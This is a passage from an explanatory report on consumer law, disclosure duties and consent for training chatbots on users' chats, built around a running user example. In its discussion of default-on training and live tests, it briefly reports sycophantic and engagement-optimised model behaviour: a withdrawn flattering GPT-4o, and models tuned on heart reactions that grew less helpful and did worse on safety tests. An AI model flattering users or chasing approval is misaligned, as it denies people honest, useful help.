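Consumer law restricts what a company may tell users about training on their chats, what it may leave out, and how it may change its terms later. It doesn't require the company to have a legal basis for the training itself. Consumer law matters most in the United States, which has no general privacy statute like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices.

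A company that trains on every chat and clearly says so from the start isn't deceiving anyone. Ruth would therefore have less protection in America than in Europe. To see how much she would have, suppose she lived in California and wrote the same messages about her brother's lithium.

### Deception and unfairness

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Leaving something out can be deceptive too. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone suffered harm.

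Unfairness is harder to prove. Congress has defined an unfair practice by three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

If the company trained on Ruth's chat after she had switched training off, deception would be easier to prove than unfairness. The setting amounted to a promise, and without it she might not have mentioned her brother's illness. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show substantial injury, and training a reward model on her chat, one of a million examples, may not injure anybody. The FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial, but the company would argue that better replies about lithium benefit the same people.

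The remedies under Section 5 of the FTC Act are weak. Users can't sue under it, because only the FTC enforces it, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation. Many states have similar laws that do let consumers sue.

### Breaking a promise

The dating service OkCupid gave almost three million of its users' photos, along with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, a company that builds facial recognition models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that OkCupid's privacy policy allowed sharing only within certain business relationships, and that Clarifai had none of these with OkCupid. According to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), the FTC alleged that OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai and that Clarifai paid nothing for the data. In March 2026 OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group agreed to a proposed order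 that forbids them to misrepresent how they handle personal data.

An earlier case against Twitter resembles chat training more closely because the data stayed inside the company. Twitter had asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used that information to target advertisements. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) recounts that the FTC charged Twitter with deception in 2022 and imposed a $150 million penalty. The FTC could impose the penalty because Twitter was already under a 2011 FTC order. A chatbot company would be doing much the same thing if it told users it kept their chats for safety review and then trained on them.

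### Hiding a material term

A company can also mislead people without stating anything false. In 2009 the FTC brought a case against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers $10 to install software that would track their "online browsing". The software also collected details of bank statements and drug prescriptions, which Sears disclosed only deep in a long licence agreement. The FTC considered this deceptive because the fine print didn't correct the impression Sears had given customers.

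The feedback exception carries a similar risk. Suppose Ruth turns off a switch labelled "Use my chats for training", and the company mentions only on a help page that a rating overrides it. She would reasonably believe that the switch covered her thumbs down. The exception is also material, since she might not have pressed the button if she had known about it.

A California appeals court was more forgiving about privacy policies in *Yeh v. Twitter*, a private lawsuit over the same phone numbers and email addresses. It held that Twitter's privacy policy clearly told users about the advertising, so the practice was neither unlawful nor unfair. On this reasoning, a feedback exception stated plainly in the privacy policy might be enough, even if few people read the policy. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) relies on the ruling in asking the FTC to end the 2022 order against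 Twitter, its predecessor. The California Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to review the case, though X says it will consider only who is entitled to sue.

### Changing the terms afterwards

Companies can also collect chats under one promise and later replace it. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warns that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms.

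The guidance cites two cases, neither of them about AI. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, after the company changed its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data with other companies. The FTC called it unfair to apply the new policy to data that Gateway had collected under the old one. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against 1Health, a genetic testing company that had expanded the kinds of companies it could share data with. Neither company had notified its existing customers or obtained their consent.

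The FTC's guidance is unclear about a common case, in which a company emails every user that it will start training on stored chats in 30 days and offers an opt-out. This isn't surreptitious, but the FTC also says that a business can't "unilaterally renege" on commitments after collecting data. That suggests users have to agree to the change, and someone who never opens the email hasn't agreed. Under the unfairness test, the company could argue that users can avoid the injury by opting out, but this argument is weak for people who have stopped using the service and no longer read its emails.

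Changes that affect only future chats are much safer, since users can decide what to type under the new terms. Anthropic's 2025 switch to an opt-out policy applied to new and resumed chats. Resumed chats only partly count as future chats, because they can contain messages the user wrote under the old terms.

The guidance is a staff blog post, so it doesn't legally bind companies. It also came late, seven months after Google updated its privacy policy in July 2023, as VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* pointed out.

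### Orders to delete models

An order to stop lying doesn't remove the advantage a company has gained from the data. The FTC has therefore required some companies to delete the models they built with it:

- Everalbum, a photo storage company, used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 it agreed to delete the photos and the models.
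- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data from children through a weight-loss app without their parents' consent. In 2022 it agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them, and to pay $1.5 million.
- Ring, Amazon's home camera company, used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent, according to the FTC. Its 2023 settlement required it to delete models derived from videos that it had reviewed unlawfully.

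Such orders make broken promises less profitable, which is valuable when the FTC can't impose a fine. The objection is that deleting a large model can cost far more than the harm caused by its use of the data, and also affects customers who did nothing wrong. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether deletion was proportionate.

Nobody has yet applied this remedy to a major chat model. The amount of retraining required would depend on when the data entered training. Developers usually train on chats after pretraining, which takes most of the computing power. A company that had saved a copy of its model from before it used the chats could repeat only the later training. This would be harder for a company like Cursor, because each of its frequent releases builds on the last. Deleting only a reward model would be easier still, but the company would keep a chat model that had already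 learned from its scores.

In the OkCupid case, Clarifai says it deleted the photos and the models trained on them. However, the FTC's case was against OkCupid and Match, and the proposed order applies to those two companies.

### What the FTC has done since 2025

The FTC has become less interested in how AI companies obtain training data. Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that the agency's attention shifted to exaggerated claims about AI products and the protection of minors. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, after the White House asked it to review past orders that might burden AI development. *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (Coyer, 2026) reports that Christopher Mufarrige, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, expected children's privacy to remain a large part of the agency's enforcement work.

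The OkCupid case shows that the FTC still enforces privacy promises when the data go to an AI company. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* treats the case as ordinary deception law, with no new theory about AI. That seems right, so the case does little to settle whether a company may train on its own users' chats after changing its terms.

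The FTC's decision on X's petition to end a 2022 order may reveal more about the agency's priorities. X argues that the order costs it millions of dollars and that ending it is critical to American leadership in AI. By default, X shares US users' public posts and Grok conversations with xAI, Grok's developer, for training. Twelve states led by Iowa supported the petition and privacy groups opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The FTC took comments until July 2 and doesn't appear to have decided. Deception would still be illegal without the order, but X would no longer face outside audits or penalties for violating it.

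In October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation that is mainly about safety incidents. *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (The News International, 2026) reports that the FTC also demanded records on privacy policies. A subpoena is a request for evidence, so it doesn't mean the agency thinks either company misled users about training.

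### What Californians can refuse

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the best-known state privacy law, gives residents several rights over their data, but no general right to refuse its use for AI training.

| What Ruth might ask | Does the CCPA give her the right? |
|---|---|
| To see, correct or delete her chats | Yes, with exceptions |
| To stop the company selling her chats, or sharing them for targeted advertising | Yes |
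| To limit the use of information about health | Only partly, since the company may still use it to improve its own service |
| To stop the company training its own model on her chats | No general right |

The law defines a sale as giving data to another company for money or anything else of value. Ruth could refuse if her company gave chats to an outside laboratory for training in return for computing power, but not if the company did the same training itself. California's privacy regulator considered a right to opt out of some training uses while drafting rules on automated decisions, but dropped it before finishing the rules in 2025.

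Two other parts of the CCPA help her indirectly. First, a company needs consent to use personal data unless the use is reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose that fits consumers' expectations or the context of collection. This rule resembles purpose limitation under the GDPR and could restrict training on old chats. Second, the law has recognised since 2025 that personal information can exist in an AI system that is able to output it. This position is closer to the European Data Protection Board's than to Hamburg's, and it could make some models subject to deletion requests.

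### Children's data

Federal law protects children under 13 more strongly than adults. An online service directed to children, or one that knows it is collecting a child's data, must notify the parents and get their verifiable consent. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) adds a separate consent for disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC states that disclosure to train or develop AI is not integral. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply.

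Suppose a homework chatbot for ten-year-olds runs on a model from another developer. The chatbot's operator may send a child's question to the developer for an answer, because the service can't work otherwise. If the developer also wants to train on the question, the operator must first get the parent's separate permission, and can't exclude the child if the parent refuses.

The FTC's standard for this permission is close to the GDPR's definition of consent, but the permission covers only disclosure to third parties. If the homework company trains its own model, one parental consent can cover both collecting the data and training on it, as long as the company's notice explains the use. A parent who objects to training might then have to keep the child off the service.

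The rule also does little to protect children who use a general chatbot when the company doesn't know their age. One exception lets a service accept a child's spoken request without parental consent, provided it uses the recording only to reply and deletes it immediately, so it can't train on the recording.

### AI vendors as eavesdroppers

Some Californians have challenged training under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law that prohibits listening in on or recording certain conversations without everyone's consent. People can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a financial loss, so a class action over millions of conversations can expose a company to enormous damages.

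A party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, so eavesdropping law is hard to apply to a company whose chatbot people use directly, unless the company passes their prompts to someone else. A ChatGPT user has sued OpenAI over alleged disclosures of her prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI argued that she had consented by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026).

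But suppose Ruth asks about ibuprofen in her pharmacy's support chat, which runs on an outside vendor's model. She thinks she is talking to the pharmacy, and the vendor might count as a third party listening in. WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes two tests that courts use:

- Under the extension test, the vendor is merely the pharmacy's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes.
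- Under the capability test, the vendor is a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

In February 2025 a federal court applied the capability test in *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about Google software that transcribes and analyses customer service calls for other businesses, including Verizon. Google said it didn't train on the calls without permission from those businesses, but the court considered this irrelevant at that stage, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* explains that the court could infer that Google had the capability because its terms allowed it to use the data if a client agreed.

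One argument for the capability test is that CIPA has a separate clause against using intercepted information, which would add little if eavesdropping itself required use. The objection is that almost any company that processes conversations is technically able to exploit them. The test may therefore treat a vendor that has promised not to train on them the same as one that trains on all of them, which would give vendors less reason to make such promises.

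In two other cases, the vendors allegedly used the conversations. *California Federal Court Refuses To Dismiss Wiretapping Class Action* (Maatman, Donoho and Norimoto, 2024) describes a lawsuit over the website chat of Peloton, the exercise bike company. The chat vendor allegedly used the conversations to improve its AI. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a woman sued over an AI assistant that takes pizza orders by phone. Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) reports that the court adopted the capability test but also noted that the vendor allegedly used calls "to improve its own product". Both lawsuits would probably have survived under the extension test too, so they are better evidence of how courts treat vendors that train on conversations than of how they treat vendors that are able to but don't.

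All of these rulings came early in the cases, when courts assume the allegations are true. Plaintiffs in federal court also have to show a concrete injury. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a federal appeals court dismissed claims over routine website tracking because it found no actual harm. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* describes this as the opposite of the approach in *Ambriz*. The title overstates the conflict, since a record of someone's clicks in an online shop is much less revealing than a conversation about medicine. California's state courts also don't have to follow the federal rule on injury.

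This litigation gives vendors another reason to offer an enterprise exclusion. A vendor that never trains on customers' conversations has a good defence under the extension test. A contract that prohibits training altogether should help more under the capability test than one that permits it with the client's agreement, as Google's did, but a court might still consider only what the technology can do. The pharmacy also has reason to want a strict contract, because plaintiffs can accuse it of helping the vendor eavesdrop.

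### Unfair practices and unfair terms in the EU

If Ruth lives in the EU, as in the original example, consumer law applies in addition to the GDPR. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements and omissions that are likely to make an average consumer make a decision she wouldn't otherwise make. This is close to the American idea of deception. In 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Facebook partly for stressing that its service was free without adequately telling new users that it would use their data commercially. Italy's highest administrative court upheld that part of the decision in 2021. A chatbot company that advertises a free service and hides that it trains on chats could face the same complaint.

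Section 5 has no close equivalent to the Unfair Contract Terms Directive. Under the directive, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. Its examples of terms that may be unfair include one that lets a company change the contract unilaterally without a valid reason stated in the contract. Companies must also write terms in plain language, and courts interpret ambiguous terms in the consumer's favour.

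An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and national courts must check for unfairness even if she doesn't raise it. If a court found the feedback exception unfair, the company couldn't use it to justify training on Ruth's rated chat. A company might argue that its privacy policy only provides information and isn't part of the contract. This defence is less convincing if users must accept the policy when they sign up, and it wouldn't help if the exception were in the terms of service.

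European consumers also depend less on one regulator. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case against Meta, that EU law allows consumer organisations to sue over data protection violations without a mandate from individual users. A consumer organisation could therefore challenge a hidden training term even if users never discovered it.

### Duties to disclose training

Rules against deception apply mostly to what a company chooses to say, so legislators have started to require disclosures. Three laws now require AI developers or other companies to disclose some information about training data.

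| Law | What the company must disclose | Does it cover chats? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | A public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | Yes, the official template asks about user data | Applies to new models since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| California AB 2013 | A high-level summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system | Indirectly, through questions about sources and personal information | In force since January 1, 2026, but xAI is challenging it |
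| Connecticut Public Act 25-113 | Whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models | Yes, if the chats are personal data | In force since July 1, 2026 |

The EU template is the most specific. Developers must state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model and, separately, whether they used data from their other products. A company that trains its chatbot on messages from its social network must therefore disclose that type of source. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026.

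AB 2013 requires developers to state where their data came from, when they collected it, whether collection continues, and whether the datasets contain personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) explains. The answer about personal information doesn't by itself show whether a developer trains on chats, because any developer that trains on web pages would have to answer yes.

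xAI sued to block the law on constitutional grounds, including free speech and property rights. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The decision doesn't establish that the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out, only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute, a free speech organisation, filed in July in support of greater transparency.

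Connecticut's rule requires less disclosure but puts it where users are more likely to look. BCLP's *Connecticut Quietly Adds AI Disclosure Mandate to Consumer Privacy Law* explains that the disclosure must be clear and conspicuous and appear in the company's privacy notice. The rule isn't limited to AI developers, so Ruth's pharmacy might have to make a disclosure too. The same amendments extended the privacy law to many smaller businesses. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Privacy and Cybersecurity Client Alert*, they also regulate retroactive changes to privacy practices, so Connecticut has a written rule on a question that the FTC has handled through individual cases.

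Ruth couldn't use any of these disclosures to find out whether a company had trained on her own chat, and only the Connecticut statement has to appear in the company's privacy notice. But the disclosures do make it harder for a company to stay vague. If a company states in its notice that it doesn't train on personal data but trains on Ruth's chat anyway, the FTC has a specific false statement to challenge under Section 5.

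## What meaningful consent would require

A company could publish everything the disclosure laws require and still train on the chats of people who never agreed to it. The law doesn't settle whether this wrongs them. Ethically, consent matters because it lets people decide what others may do with things they have a claim over, including what they say in confidence.

Consent of this kind has four conditions:

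1. Information: before the user types anything, the company tells her the facts that could change her decision.
2. Understanding: she grasps what those facts mean for her.
3. Voluntariness: she can refuse without losing something she needs, and nobody manipulates her answer.
4. Ability to withdraw: she can change her mind later, with a real effect.

Most chatbot companies instead offer a setting that permits training until the user switches it off. Ruth found the setting and switched it off, which most users don't do.

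### What users know about training

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. More than half didn't know that companies could train on what they typed, and another tenth believed that companies didn't train on it. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher awareness in a smaller British sample. It described the practice and asked whether people had heard of it, which is easier to say yes to than a question about one's own data.

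Two organisations with a stake in the results have also run polls. DuckDuckGo, which ran *Survey*, sells a rival, more private chatbot service. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports a Gallup poll about Meta's plan to train on social media data, a plan noyb opposed.

| Survey | Sample | Knew about the training | Knew they could opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | 906 weekly chatbot users, UK, mid-2024 | 35.8% | 14.1% |
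| Malki and colleagues | 211 monthly chatbot users, UK | 75.8% had heard of it | 28.9% |
| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 adults, US, June 2026 | 47% | no figure |
| noyb | 1,000 Meta users, Germany, 2025 | 73% had heard of the plan | no figure |

The samples differ too much to show a trend, but both British surveys found that few people knew about the opt-out. The German poll suggests that sending a notice doesn't solve the problem. Meta had notified its users and the press had covered the plan widely, yet only about 40% of users remembered seeing Meta's notice. Even people who follow the industry can miss the default. The technology journalist Kantrowitz (2026) wrote in March, in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings*, that he had only just learned of it.

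Users who know about the toggle often misunderstand it. Malki and colleagues showed people a mock settings screen and asked what opting out of training would do. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that it would stop future training but not remove what the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from their data, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data regardless. Almost half expected that deleting their chats would remove what the model had learned from them within a few days. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 American users, recruited partly through friends and social media, and similarly found that people could be aware of privacy risks without knowing how to protect themselves.

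Users can meet the condition of understanding even though researchers can't say exactly what a model learns from one chat. They don't need to know what a reward model is, just as patients can consent to an operation without knowing much anatomy. A company could fit what users do need to know on one screen: training can change the answers strangers get, staff may read their chats, there is a small chance that details from those chats will resurface, and opting out later won't undo training that has already happened.

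### Whether users can refuse and withdraw

The toggle does better at making consent voluntary, because people who switch it off can generally keep using the same chatbot, but its wording is a weakness. Kantrowitz reports that the setting is called "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT and "Help Improve Claude" in Claude. Jennifer King, lead author of *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, told him that such labels appeal to people's sense of the social good and obscure what the companies are doing.

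Training on chats often does improve a model, and saying so isn't manipulation, but the labels give only this reason to agree and leave out the reasons to refuse. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports an experiment in which one student noticed the setting and said she would opt out, then read ChatGPT's description of it and decided to keep sharing. She didn't explain why, so the description may have informed her or merely reassured her.

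Withdrawing consent affects only future training. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) tells users that an objection stops later training, but that current technology can't remove the influence of data already in a model. The same authority holds that language models store no personal data. The two positions are compatible if the influence that remains in the model is not information about anyone.

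People can validly consent to things they can't undo, such as surgery or publishing an interview, as long as they know this beforehand. With a default-on toggle, however, the company may start training on a user's chats, which can't be undone, before she has made any decision. The company could largely avoid this by excluding a new user's chats from training for the first month and reminding her of the setting before the month ends.

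### The argument for training by default

A defender of the default-on toggle doesn't have to claim that silent users have consented. The argument can be that the company doesn't need their consent:

1. All users gain from the better and safer models that training on chats produces.
2. The cost to each user is small.
3. Refusal is easy for anyone who minds.
4. Therefore the company may train on the chats of everyone who hasn't refused.

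Fairness adds to the argument's appeal. Someone who opts out still uses a chatbot that other people's chats have improved, and the chatbot would be worse for everyone if they all opted out.

Training on users' reactions doesn't always help users, which weakens the claim about shared gains. Meta's models trained on heart reactions became less helpful, and OpenAI had to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o. The defender can answer that developers noticed these failures, and that learning from follow-up messages can improve a model. That is a good defence of some uses of chats, but the toggle permits the bad uses too. Ruth might gladly help a model get lithium doses right and still refuse to help it earn more hearts, but the setting doesn't let her choose one without the other.

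Evidence supports the claim that training on interaction logs does users little harm. Malki and colleagues described ten privacy scenarios, and people worried least about training, with 73.9% slightly concerned or not concerned at all. DuckDuckGo found that 58% of Americans were uncomfortable with it, but people can be uncomfortable with something without worrying much about it. Some of the British participants were also cynical about protecting their privacy at all, so low concern may partly be resignation.

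A small average harm can still fall heavily on a few people. Suppose training on the chats of 100 million users gives each of them a one-in-a-million risk of serious exposure. The expected number of people harmed is 100, and they will tend to be those who disclosed the most. A company can reduce this risk without giving up the default. King and colleagues found that Microsoft excludes the contents of uploaded files from training, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI say they may use them. Filtering out health chats would also help, including for people like Ruth's brother.

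The claim that refusal is easy is the weakest. Switching off a toggle takes seconds, but only for someone who knows it exists, and just 7.1% of Malki and colleagues' participants had ever opted out. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer science students use a simulated ChatGPT. In the first session, none of them looked for the training setting. In the second, when students tried to send sensitive details, a panel appeared that also pointed to the setting. Four opted out and five kept sharing. Ten students handling invented data can't establish a general rate, but the result suggests that a 7% opt-out rate greatly understates how many people would refuse if someone showed them the choice.

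Opting out was also harder with some companies than with others. In 2025, King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out in Google's and Meta's policies, although by March 2026 Kantrowitz could give instructions for opting out in Gemini.

Defenders of the opt-out default can best reply that three-quarters of the people in Malki and colleagues' survey who knew about the opt-out hadn't used it. Many of them were probably content to let the company train on their chats, though others may never have got round to changing the setting. The default does little harm to these informed users. The argument extends to everyone else only if the company makes sure they know about the opt-out too. But a company that can explain the opt-out to every user can also ask for consent in the same message. Defenders and critics of the default would then disagree only about users who ignore the message.

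### The argument for asking first

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. People disclose things to a chatbot in one setting, and training moves the data to another.
2. Most people don't know about this move.
3. The silence of someone who doesn't know isn't agreement.
4. Therefore the company should ask before it trains.

The idea of settings comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, privacy isn't secrecy. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the context it came from. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness but not to tell her employer. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, list the five features that describe a flow. Applied to Ruth's chat, they show what training changes:

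| Feature of the flow | Answering Ruth | Training a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | A diagnosis, a drug and a dose | The same |
| Person it is about | Ruth's brother, and Ruth | The same |
| Sender | Ruth | The company's chat service |
| Recipient | The company's chat service | The company's training team, and possibly strangers through the model |
| Terms on which it moves | Only to help her with the message | To improve the product in whatever way the company chooses |

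A chatbot's design encourages people to treat the chat as a private conversation. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) writes, "The interface invites intimacy; the fine print reserves broad rights". For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. Most didn't believe that it cared about them or shared their feelings, but they told it more than they otherwise would have because it was useful and seemed to understand their situation in depth. A label reminding users that they are talking to a machine therefore wouldn't address the cause of the extra disclosure.

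One objection to Nissenbaum's theory is that norms change. If everyone comes to expect chatbots to learn from chats, training will fit the context. Tran and colleagues' own experiment is also evidence against the theory. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which ChatGPT shared their conversations with someone, and asked how appropriate this was on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 37.6. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurance company, or whether the purpose was AI training, advertising or fighting terrorism. If context matters as much as Nissenbaum argues, the ratings should have varied with both.

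Consent mattered only slightly. Ratings were about 4 points lower when the company hadn't told people about the collection than when it had asked for their consent beforehand. When it had told them without asking, ratings were only 0.4 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, these results favour clear notice over a request for permission, but asking may have made so little difference because the scenarios said only that the company had asked, not that the user had agreed.

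Other answers in the same survey fit contextual integrity better. People were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its replies (62.9 out of 100), but unwilling to have that history used to make their social media posts more popular (26.6). They apparently do care where a chat goes when they consider one concrete use at a time. Seven details changed at once in each of the 30 scenarios, so people may have stopped paying attention to most of the details.

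Whether the premise that people are ignorant is true depends on what they need to know. Malki and colleagues' figure of 75.8% contradicts it if people only need to have heard that companies train on chats, but both British surveys strongly support it if people also need to know that they can refuse.

Silence sometimes amounts to agreement. When a committee chair asks whether anyone objects and nobody speaks, the members have agreed, because they all heard the question, knew how the chair would interpret their silence and had a moment to object. A user who has never heard of the opt-out setting is more like a member who was out of the room. Someone who read a clear notice and did nothing is closer to the silent committee member, so these conditions don't rule out default-on training for well-informed users.

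A practical objection to asking users for consent is that few would say yes. Only 7% of the Germans in noyb's poll wanted Meta to use their data for AI. MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025) reports that 66% actively opposed it, which leaves about a quarter who took neither side. A developer that got chats from only 7% of its users would need about 14 times as long to collect as much data as it would from all of them. But most people's likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask them. The poll was also about years of social media posts, and people may feel differently about helping a chatbot they use every day. Some will agree if they get something in return, as WildChat's users did when they gave it their logs in exchange for free access.

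The company could also ask every user to choose, with neither answer selected in advance, and leave out the chats of anyone who doesn't reply. This adds one click for each user, and the company hears from people who would never have opened the settings menu.

### Users who click and users who don't

Training on users' reactions raises a consent problem beyond whether a company may use Ruth's words. Her reaction influences what the company rewards, and therefore how the model treats everyone. Ruth can consent to the use of her own chat, but neither she nor anyone else who gives feedback can consent on behalf of the people who will get the resulting answers.

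The people who press buttons are few. To make up for this, Han and colleagues gave messages with hearts about 100 times the weight they have in real traffic. Differences between groups then matter a great deal. If a tenth of users give hearts three times as often as everyone else, they supply a quarter of all hearts:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 3}{0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1} = 0.25$$

If that tenth likes warm goodbyes, the other nine-tenths will get more of them too.

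Opting out makes this worse, because a user who refuses training to protect her privacy also gives up her influence on the model. The people who worry most about privacy therefore have the least say in how chatbots handle private matters. The feedback exception gives Ruth some influence back, but only if she lets the whole conversation be used for training.

One could reply that small groups have always shaped these models, since the alternative to users' reactions is usually a few hundred paid annotators who follow the company's instructions and are hardly more representative. Users who click also have only limited power over the rest, because the company decides which clicks count and how much. Han and colleagues admit that developers often choose a signal based on "vibes" at first and check its quality later. Better consent forms wouldn't change this, since the complaint is about who holds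 power rather than who agreed to share data.

### Experiments on users

Users also take part in experiments without knowing it. When Meta tested models trained on users' heart reactions, it randomly assigned people to different versions. Ruth's opt-out wouldn't have kept her out of such a test, because it only covers training on her chats and doesn't affect which model answers her.

The best-known precedent is a Facebook experiment published in 2014. Researchers altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones (Chiong, 2014, *Informed consent in social media research*). People who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative words (Bit by Bit, *Emotional Contagion*). Critics objected that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had properly reviewed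 the ethics.

The researchers argued in the paper that accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy constituted informed consent (quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment*). But the journal's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* acknowledged the questions about consent and opting out. The PNAS editor wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been "fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent", as Chow (2014) reported in *Journal responds after controversial Facebook emotion study*.

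Companies can defend live tests by arguing that if it would be acceptable to give everyone version A or to give everyone version B, it is hard to see what is wrong with giving each version to half the users to find out which is better. Yet people tend to object to the comparison even when they would accept either version alone, which *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* calls the "A/B illusion". *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* makes a related point about medicine, where evaluating a minor change to usual care may count as quality improvement rather than research, even when patients are randomised.

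This argument is persuasive for a test of two fonts or two equally safe models. It fails when the company wouldn't be justified in giving one of the versions to everybody. The versions Meta trained on heart reactions did worse on safety tests, and OpenAI's A/B test exposed people to the sycophantic GPT-4o. A chatbot that someone confides in could plausibly affect their mood more than a rearranged News Feed does.

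The health communication review suggests asking for consent when a test touches on sensitive topics or could be manipulative, or telling people afterwards if advance notice would spoil the result. A chatbot company could do this by inviting users to join a standing group of testers and letting them leave at any time. But Meta's estimate of the gain in hearts was imprecise even with at least a million prompts per version, so a small group of volunteers would miss most effects of that kind. Volunteers also may not be typical users. It seems reasonable to require specific consent only for tests that could affect people's health, beliefs or emotional state, and to cover the rest with a general notice and a way to opt out.

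### User panels and data trusts

If individual consent can't justify decisions that affect everyone, users could make some of those decisions together. One proposal is for the company to pay a random sample of its users to serve on a panel. It would brief them and ask which reactions it should reward in training, or whether it should train on health chats at all. With 500 people, the margin of error on a vote would be about 4 percentage points. Unlike data from heart reactions, the panel would include people who never rate anything, and it could include people who have opted out of training.

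The company would still choose the questions, and it could ignore the answers unless it had bound itself to follow them. The panel would need confidential information to judge a training method, and the company might not want to reveal that information. People who accept the invitation may also differ from those who decline. And a majority can be indifferent to a minority's problem. Malki and colleagues found low concern, so a panel might well vote to train on everyone's chats by default. That vote would make the policy more legitimate, but Ruth wouldn't have consented, so she would still need her own right to refuse.

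In a data trust, independent trustees manage people's data, or people's rights over it, and have a duty to act in those people's interests. Ruth could join a trust that allows training for medical accuracy but not for engagement, and the trustees would negotiate those terms and check that the company kept to them. This would give her the choice that the toggle doesn't offer, and she wouldn't have to read every new privacy policy.

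A trust has bargaining power only if it has many members. A company could easily do without 1% of its chats, and people who never find the toggle are unlikely to join a trust. Trustees paid from AI companies' licence fees would have a reason to approve more training than their members want. If the trust stored the chats, they could leak from there too, so it would do better to hold only the permissions. Consent under the GDPR must also be specific, and a general instruction to "decide for me" may not qualify.

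Both proposals also represent only users. Ruth's brother would have a say only if the panel or the trust reserved places for people who appear in other people's chats.

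## Opt-out settings and what they leave out

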